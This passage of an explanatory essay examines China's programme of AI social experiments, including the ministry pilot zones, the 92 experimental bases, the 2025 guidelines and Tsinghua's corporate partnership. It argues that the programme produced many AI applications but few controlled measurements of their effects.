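Copying whichever adjustment seems to work can also mislead people. Suppose 20 towns each adjust their AI services in a different way and none of the adjustments has any effect. Satisfaction scores will still change by chance, with a standard deviation of, say, 3 points. On average, the luckiest town will show a rise of about 5.6 points. Other towns that copy its adjustment should expect no improvement, because the rise was due to chance.

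The remedy is to put designed experiments back into the process. Officials could introduce the most promising adjustment in ten new towns chosen at random and compare them with ten others. They could also make one change at a time and record in advance what they expect. A process like this could justify the team's claims about causes in a way that millions of people adjusting to AI on their own could not, however much they learned.

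Xu offers a more orderly version, treating AI social experiments as a form of experimentalist governance carried out within safe limits and according to a plan. His main model is the regulatory sandbox, where a company tests a product for a limited time under official supervision. Before a trial, organisers would set forbidden areas, grade the risks and prepare for emergencies. Trials of high-risk systems would start small and expand only once the risks were under control, and the authorities could stop a test if serious danger appeared.

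This is safer than open-ended trial and adjustment, but it does not guarantee better evidence. Xu cites as a success an AI system for handling local incidents in Hangzhou's Yuhang district, where the average handling time fell by more than 30%, but he gives no figure for a similar district without the system. He also warns that companies may hide risks or alter data, and that trials confined to leading firms may miss the needs of small businesses and vulnerable people.

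Su's most controversial proposal is to exempt some companies from liability. In tests of whether a technology works, a company would not be liable for unexpected technical errors if it had followed its registered plan and stayed within the risk limits. In trials of wider use, the exemption would cover only minor harm caused by the technology's inherent limits. Companies would have to register the risks beforehand, carry out their safety measures and report regularly, and they would remain liable for serious harm caused deliberately or by gross negligence.

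The exemption would encourage companies to take part, and without them there may be little to test. It would also leave some injured people with nobody to sue. Xu would give participants complaint procedures, mediation and help with the burden of proof in court, but these are of limited use against a company that is exempt from liability. He does not propose a compensation fund or compulsory insurance, either of which would let companies experiment while compensating people who are injured, such as a care home resident who falls.

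## How did Chinese policymakers take up the idea?

The Ministry of Science and Technology acted first, issuing its *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* in August 2019, a few months after Su's appeal. The ministry asked the pilot zones, which are cities and districts, to demonstrate AI technology, test policies, run social experiments and build infrastructure. It wanted the experiments to be "long-term and interdisciplinary", and to record how AI changed people's behaviour, organisations, employment and incomes.

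This was a serious research brief, but the ministry did little to enforce it. A city normally needed a core AI industry worth more than 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) to apply. It also had to submit a construction plan, but the plan did not have to include a study design. Each December the local government had to send the ministry a summary of its work, which nobody was required to publish, though the ministry did want officials to "promptly propagandize new progress, new results, and new breakthroughs". So a city could meet every requirement without publishing an evaluation, and it had little reason to publicise a failure.

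*China to build 20 new AI innovative development pilot zones* (2019), a brief English report from the state news agency Xinhua, covers the zones' economic aims and entry requirements but doesn't mention the social experiments. The ministry had approved 11 zones by March 2020 and planned to have about 20 by 2023, according to *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020), a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

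In September 2020, the Ministry of Science and Technology replaced its rules with the *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2020), which added the aim of finding new ways to build an intelligent society. A passage on social experiments in the Beijing Normal University newsletter probably comes from this revision. The newsletter dates the passage to 2019, but the same extract mentions a Chengdu–Chongqing economic circle that does not appear in the 2019 text.

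If that is right, both versions call for long-term, interdisciplinary research but differ on what researchers should study. The later passage calls for continuous observation of AI's "comprehensive impact" on individuals, organisations and society, and no longer mentions employment or income. This wording is broader but vaguer, and a city could follow it and report on AI's impact without counting jobs.

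### What one city did with the instructions

In April 2021, the government of Suzhou, a manufacturing city near Shanghai, published *苏州市建设国家新一代人工智能创新发展试验区实施方案*. In it, the government promised to speed up long-cycle social experiments and to become a model area for them, with an emphasis on "humanistic care". It listed three tasks under this heading: a platform for managing the city, a system for sharing data between departments, and a combined online and offline service for residents.

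These are ordinary digital government projects. Suzhou's officials did not name a comparison group or an effect on residents to measure for any of them. They assigned the work to government departments and local utilities, but not to any research institution. They were much more precise about industry, setting targets for 2023 that included a core AI sector worth more than 30 billion yuan and over 1,000 AI companies.

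The city also appointed nine advisers. Five were scientists or engineers, and four were executives from Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The group had no sociologist or economist to study the effects of AI systems.

Suzhou's plan shows that a local government could adopt Su's vocabulary and carry on with projects it would probably have wanted anyway. Better public services may well have helped people in Suzhou, and researchers could have tested this cheaply by introducing the services in some districts before others. Other cities may have run such tests.

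### The 92 bases

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, pursued a second line of policy. In May 2021 it and five other departments published a list of "typical cases" from the previous year's AI social experiments. The newsletter reproduces the nine cases in education, which include a course-selection system in the city of Yuncheng and a smart calligraphy project in Guangzhou. The departments labelled all nine "application cases" (应用案例). An application case shows that people are using a technology, but it need not show how the technology affected them.

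That same month, eight departments invited applications to become national experimental bases, and in September they named 92. Ten were comprehensive bases, each covering a city or county, and 82 were specialised bases working in a single field. Of the 19 specialised bases in education, 11 were universities or colleges and eight were local areas.

The departments required each base to have three partners: one to supply the technology, one to use it and one to do the research. This improved on Suzhou's plan because it made somebody responsible for analysing the data. But the first task of every base was to build "application scenarios", meaning places where people use AI. Social experiments came under the second task, as one of several methods for summarising experience. The departments also wanted the bases, by 2025, to produce policies, standards and "models" for others to follow, so people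 who hoped their base would become a model had a reason to make it look successful.

In December 2021 the central commission for cybersecurity put the experiments into its national informatisation plan for 2021 to 2025. Box 13 of the plan lists experiments in six fields. Elder care is one, and the other five are:

- Medicine. How AI affects patients and medical staff, and what its use in disease control does to privacy and ethics.
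- City management. How AI affects administrative efficiency, traffic and residents' satisfaction.
- Environment. How AI could help to run and supervise environmental protection, and what this means for privacy and data security.
- Education. How AI affects teaching, pupils and society.
- Risk prevention. How to combine AI with satellites, video surveillance and emergency broadcasting to detect accidents and disasters early.

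The commission asked good questions about medicine and education, but its entry on risk prevention mostly describes a warning system to develop rather than an effect to study. Box 13 sets no study design, sample size or deadline for any field, so the quality of the research depended on whoever carried it out.

### What happened at the sites

In June 2021 the Education Ministry held two training courses in Beijing on how to run social experiments, one for about 30 researchers from six institutions and another for more than 100 officials, head teachers and teachers from ten regions. Su, the head of the Cyberspace Administration's national expert group on social experiments, lectured at the first, and Huang, the group's deputy head, lectured at the second.

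Seven of the education bases described their progress at a meeting in April 2022. Zhejiang University had set up an expert committee, Guangzhou had created four centres, and Peking University presented its plans and expected outputs. Researchers from Central China Normal University planned to study the positive effect that a classroom app could have on teaching and learning. The wording may just be loose, but a fair test would also allow for the app having no effect or a bad one. There is no record of any of the seven presenting a measured comparison, though the bases were only seven months old, which is too soon to expect results from a long study.

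Some work given the new label had begun before Su's appeal. A Beijing Normal University project to test educational apps started in 2016, and its team now describes it as a social experiment that will run until 2026. The team tests about 150 apps a year and reports problems to companies and the government. It says this helped to cut advertising links by more than 30% on average. This is a practical benefit for pupils, but the team could have inspected the apps without a theory of social experiments.

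Another of the university's projects, begun in 2018, trained 5,039 head teachers from 4,517 schools to use technology. In follow-up surveys, 81% said they had a clear path for digitising their schools. This is encouraging, but the result is self-reported, and the team does not report how many would have said the same without the training.

Teachers also ran their own small studies. Li Mengfei, a Shanghai secondary school teacher, gave pupils software that scored them as they read classical Chinese aloud, and reported that their recitation improved. East China Normal University, which helped organise this work, presented it as a social experiment. The university does not mention a comparison class in its account, so the pupils may have improved simply because they practised more.

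By 2025 the programme had grown considerably. Su told a United Nations meeting that it had 92 bases, more than 2,000 application scenarios and about 30,000 participants, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Launch / Award Event #52 Intelligent Society Development & Governance Research* (2025). That is about 15 participants per scenario:

30,000 ÷ 2,000 = 15

Su did not explain who counted as a participant. If he meant the people the researchers were studying, a typical scenario was far too small to detect a modest effect. If he meant the staff running the scenarios, the figure does not show how large the studies were.

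In the same speech, Su called the scheme an "artificial intelligence application program". He was speaking English to a foreign audience, so his wording may not mean much, but it fairly describes much of the bases' work. He was there to present a book of ten stories, on subjects such as education in remote mountain areas and safety at work, which he said showed AI improving people's lives. Such stories can give officials ideas to try, but because the authors chose them, they cannot show how often such projects succeed.

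### Guidelines for experiments, four years later

On 10 June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration and the State Administration for Market Regulation jointly set out a procedure for the experiments in *智能社会发展与治理标准化指引（2025版）*, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The guidelines divide an experiment into preparation, measurement and feedback. Researchers should choose a suitable type of experiment, sample properly, set up experimental and control groups, and turn their questions into things they can measure, such as whether face recognition makes people feel safer or whether self-driving cars change how far people travel. They should also carry out any necessary ethics review and treat vulnerable people fairly when assigning participants to groups.

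This is the closest Chinese policy has come to Su's method, but it arrived almost four years after the government named the bases, in the year their standards were due. The procedure is also optional. Local governments, companies and researchers are only invited to use the guidelines for reference, although Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of digital regulations, classes the guidelines as a testing requirement.

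The procedure also leaves gaps after the data are collected. It includes an evaluation of how well the organisers built the scenario, managed risks, carried out their plan and used the results. The organisers then send the results to "relevant parties", but they don't have to publish them. A base that found no benefit could follow every step, and the public might never hear about it. Further standards may help, since the two agencies also want rules for checking whether an experiment followed proper methods and measured accurately.

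The agencies call standards "an important result" of AI social experiments and propose them for nine fields, from elder care to the courts, but they cite no completed experiment in support of any of them. It is also hard to find rules or standards elsewhere that rest on a result from the programme. Some standards don't need experimental evidence, such as a rule that companies must tell people when they are dealing with AI. But evidence-based governance would require the government to gather evidence about pupils before it sets a standard for, say, how much schools should use an AI tutor.

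### The institutions around the idea

Tsinghua set up its Institute for Intelligent Society Governance in 2019, and that October it hosted the first national conference on AI social experiments. More than 100 people attended, and Su chaired the opening. Li Meng (李萌), then a vice-minister of science and technology, told them that the experiments were a form of long-term social observation and should be an important part of the pilot zones' work. He asked for long-term staffing, funding and data collection. His description fits Su's loose definition of an experiment, and it may help explain why officials did not insist on control groups at the start.

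The field got its own journal, the *Journal of Intelligent Society*, in November 2022. Harbin Engineering University publishes it under the supervision of China's industry ministry. The July 2024 issue has articles on childcare, older people's internet use and their willingness to buy health technology, but none of its research articles has "experiment" in the title. One issue is a small sample, but it suggests that the journal covers the intelligent society in general, not just social experiments.

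The Cyberspace Administration also promoted the idea abroad. In 2022 it organised a session with Su's institute at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum, where speakers called for an international platform to share data from AI social experiments. This was one of the programme's better ideas, because other researchers could have used the data to check the results. *Intelligent Society Governance Based on Experimentalism*, a proposal for a later session at the forum, covers how governments should use experimental results to improve their policies and how they could design better experiments. These were sensible questions, but the 92 bases had started work without settled answers.

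Su's work also has a corporate partner. In 2023 Tsinghua and Runze (润泽), a data-centre company that also calls itself Range, set up a joint institute with Su as its president. Tsinghua University's *Joint Institute for Intelligent Society* (2024) lists two aims that could conflict: assessing the social effects of intelligent technology, and speeding up the development and responsible use of general AI. Runze sells computing power, so it gains when people use more AI. Its chair, Zhou Chaonan (周超男), compiled the book of ten stories with Su, and she told the United Nations meeting that the company planned a fund for Tsinghua staff and students working on the subject.

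This is a reason to have an outside team evaluate the joint institute's experiments, and to have the researchers commit in advance to publishing whatever they find. None of it shows that Runze has changed a finding, and many good researchers take money from companies.

On 17 October 2026 Su's institute, the joint institute and another Tsinghua centre held their fifth forum on the intelligent society. Zhou said the partners would carry out a social experiment on "agents serving people", meaning AI systems that can carry out tasks for people somewhat independently. It isn't clear whether the experiment has begun. In 肖's account, Zhou describes it as still to come, while Gu Binglin (顾秉林), a former president of Tsinghua, praises the institute for carrying it out. 肖 doesn't say who will take part, what the researchers will measure or whether there will be a comparison group.

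The results could be useful to the government if they come soon. The Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued a policy on AI agents in May 2026, according to the administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). It is too late for an experiment to inform the first version of that policy, but the results could still improve later versions.

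### How much of this was Su's doing?

At the October forum, Wang Qinmin (王钦敏), a former vice-chair of China's top political advisory body, said that the 2019 appeal by scholars from Tsinghua and elsewhere had gradually become national policy. Wang is a senior figure, but he was a guest of Su's institute and had little reason to credit the idea to anyone else.

The timing supports him, but the similar wording is weaker evidence than it looks. Su and Huang's *Guangming Daily* article came out in December 2019, after the ministry had called for much the same kind of experiment. If those were the only two texts, they could have borrowed from the ministry.

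The later documents are stronger evidence of Su's influence. Su and Huang wrote in the December article that experiments would help people accurately identify AI's challenges and grasp "the laws of social evolution in the age of AI" (人工智能时代社会演进的规律). The passage that probably comes from the 2020 revision makes the same two points in the same order and repeats the 13-character Chinese phrase exactly. That phrase does not appear in the 2019 guidelines. Officials probably took it from Su's group, unless both were drawing on an earlier proposal.

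The 2025 guidelines similarly match an earlier research article by Su and Huang. In the article, Su and Huang recommend using control groups and turning broad concepts into clearly defined variables. They describe AI's impact on "operating patterns" and "behavioural trajectories" (运转模式、行为轨迹), and the guidelines use the same terms to explain the same step. Su and Huang also led the regulator's expert group, so they had a direct way to influence the experiments.

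Outside accounts neither confirm nor contradict this. CSET, Xinhua and SESEC describe the policies without mentioning Su, but short summaries of government documents rarely explain who came up with the policies.

However, Chinese ministries had already been trying out policies in selected places for decades, so Su did not have to persuade the government to experiment. Even at the launch of Su's book, a vice-chair of Tsinghua's council credited China's "long-standing tradition of experimental governance". The State Council and Xi had also shown interest in AI's social effects before Su's appeal.

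Most likely, the government already routinely ran pilots and wanted to spread AI, and Su's group persuaded it to add research on AI's social effects. This would also explain why the programme produced many applications but few measurements. Local officials knew how to choose a site, build something and present it as a model, but most had no experience of finding a comparison group or reporting a disappointing result, and the published rules did not require either until 2025.
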